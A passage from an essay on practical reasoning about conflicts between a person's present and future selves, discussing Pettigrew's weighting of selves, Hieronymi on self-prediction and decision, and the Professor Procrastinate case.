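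Another approach is to look for a whole policy that both selves would accept. On any evening, the drinker values a drink that night at +2.5 and a drink on each later evening at −2.5. With a month ahead of her, she would rather never drink than drink every night. Her later selves would agree, except on the last two evenings of the month. But even those who accept the policy would most like to drink while the others abstain, so Schelling's doubt about who will hold them to it remains.

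An updateless agent, of the kind Demski and colleagues studied, acts as if it didn't yet know which situation it was in, so it doesn't ask for an exemption. It would drink the toxin and be a millionaire. But it isn't clear how much a person should pretend not to know. The landowner could imagine that he doesn't know whether he is the young socialist or the middle-aged owner, but he would then have to decide how much weight to give each of them.

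### Weighing all the selves

Pettigrew writes in Open for Debate that he came to the problem of conflict between earlier and later selves while deciding whether to adopt a child, which he knew might change what he valued. He proposes that a person should think of herself as a collective of past, present and future selves. The present self makes decisions for the collective, like an officeholder who will later hand over to a successor. She owes her future selves some weight in her decisions because they will live with the results. She may also owe some to past selves, if they made sacrifices that put her where she is.

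Suppose someone values remaining childless at 6.5, and would go on doing so if she never adopted. She now values adopting at 4, but expects to value it at 10 once she has a child. If $w$ is the weight she gives her future self and the rest goes to her present one, adopting scores

$$4(1-w)+10w=4+6w$$

This is higher than 6.5 when $w$ is above about 0.42. With a weight of 0.45 she should adopt, even though she doesn't want to now, and with a weight of 0.35 she shouldn't. Pettigrew thinks she may give her present values somewhat more weight, as both of these weights do. He admits that his argument doesn't fix the weights exactly, so it can permit opposite choices in the cases where people want guidance. The argument also needs a scale for comparing the two selves' values.

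The extra weight for the present self causes further trouble when the selves take turns. Suppose that each self gives itself 60% of the weight and the other 40%, and that a plan would bring the earlier self a benefit of $a$ and the later self a loss of $b$. The earlier self approves if $0.6a>0.4b$, or when $a$ is more than two-thirds of $b$. The later self approves only if $0.4a>0.6b$, or when $a$ is more than one and a half times $b$. They disagree when $a$ is between these two values. If keeping the estates matters as much to the landowner as giving them away did to the young man, then $a$ equals $b$ and the two disagree, even though each gives the other's values considerable weight.

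The gap closes only if both selves use the same weights, much as Lattimore and Hutter's agents had to keep the same relative weights for future dates. But it is hard to see who could set the weights for both. A young socialist who thought wealth had corrupted his successor would hardly agree to equal shares. The landowner has little reason to favour the young man out of gratitude either, since he inherited the estates and the young man sacrificed nothing for them.

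### Predicting or deciding

Some of these agreements require the earlier self to predict what her later self will do. Many philosophers have distrusted predicting one's own choices. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, argues that predicting and deciding are different but compatible. Someone who predicts that she will lose a match relies on evidence that her opponent is better, while someone who decides to lose relies on reasons for losing. Both expect to lose, but no amount of evidence that she will lose amounts to a decision to lose.

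Hieronymi starts with what she calls happy cases, in which people predict that they will do what they think they should. For example, a friend who knows a woman well may assure her that she will decide to adopt a child. The woman can believe the friend completely before she has made up her mind, and then decide for her own reasons. People's confidence that their resolve will hold can even be a reason to start something difficult, such as exposing wrongdoing at work.

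Like Gallow in the case of the smoker's lungs, Hieronymi distinguishes whether something is certain from whether it depends on a person's decisions. She gives the example of a genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming fatal whatever the patient does. The patient can only plan around the outcome, even though it is uncertain. A person's decision to marry her partner, however, is still hers to make even if it is certain.

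*Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* discusses an argument by the philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi that a person deciding whether to get up can't count the likelihood that she will stay in bed as a reason either way, since she can overturn it by getting up. But she can still predict a different, later choice. The argument therefore doesn't rule out bundling, because today's self is predicting what she will do about next week's task.

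The unhappy cases are the ones that lead people to oppose themselves. In *Knowing Yourself*, Baker discusses the well-known example of Professor Procrastinate, who is the best person to review a friend's book but knows that he will never write the review if he accepts. The worst outcome would be no review at all. *Actualists* say he should decline because he would not write it, while *possibilists* say he should accept because he is able to.

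Baker thinks both answers have absurd consequences. Possibilists would have people walk into disasters they can foresee. Actualists seem to excuse people from their obligations because they would neglect them anyway. In one of his examples, Sarah can save everyone in a power plant by holding down a lever, but a spider is on it and she knows she would choose to let go. If she sounds the alarm and runs, half the people will survive. It may be better for her to run than to let them all die, but she can hardly justify the deaths by saying she would otherwise have chosen something worse.

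Hieronymi recommends looking for a strategy that makes the best outcome possible, such as a bet that raises the stakes for finishing the review. If Procrastinate can't find one, he should decline the review. She still regards his need to plan around himself as a defect, because he can't count on his later self to act on what he now sees as the best reasons. But the defect is ordinary weakness of will, and he isn't evading responsibility by taking precautions against it.

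How a person uses the prediction also matters. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* proposes an "anti-opportunism" constraint, which forbids people to use their expected failings as an excuse for taking benefits they would otherwise have to give up. In one of the paper's examples, which Hieronymi quotes, Pierre is bad at keeping secrets. He reasons that he will eventually betray a friend's secret, so he may as well do it now and impress the popular crowd. In another version, he reveals it early to somebody harmless because he would otherwise blurt it out when it could do more damage. He makes the same prediction in both versions, but uses it to protect his friend only in the second.

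This standard allows the drinker to pour her whisky away because she expects to want it tomorrow, but not to drink it tonight on the grounds that she is bound to drink it tomorrow anyway. After some months of sober evenings, she may be able to leave a bottle in the cupboard, predict that she won't open it, and decide each evening not to.
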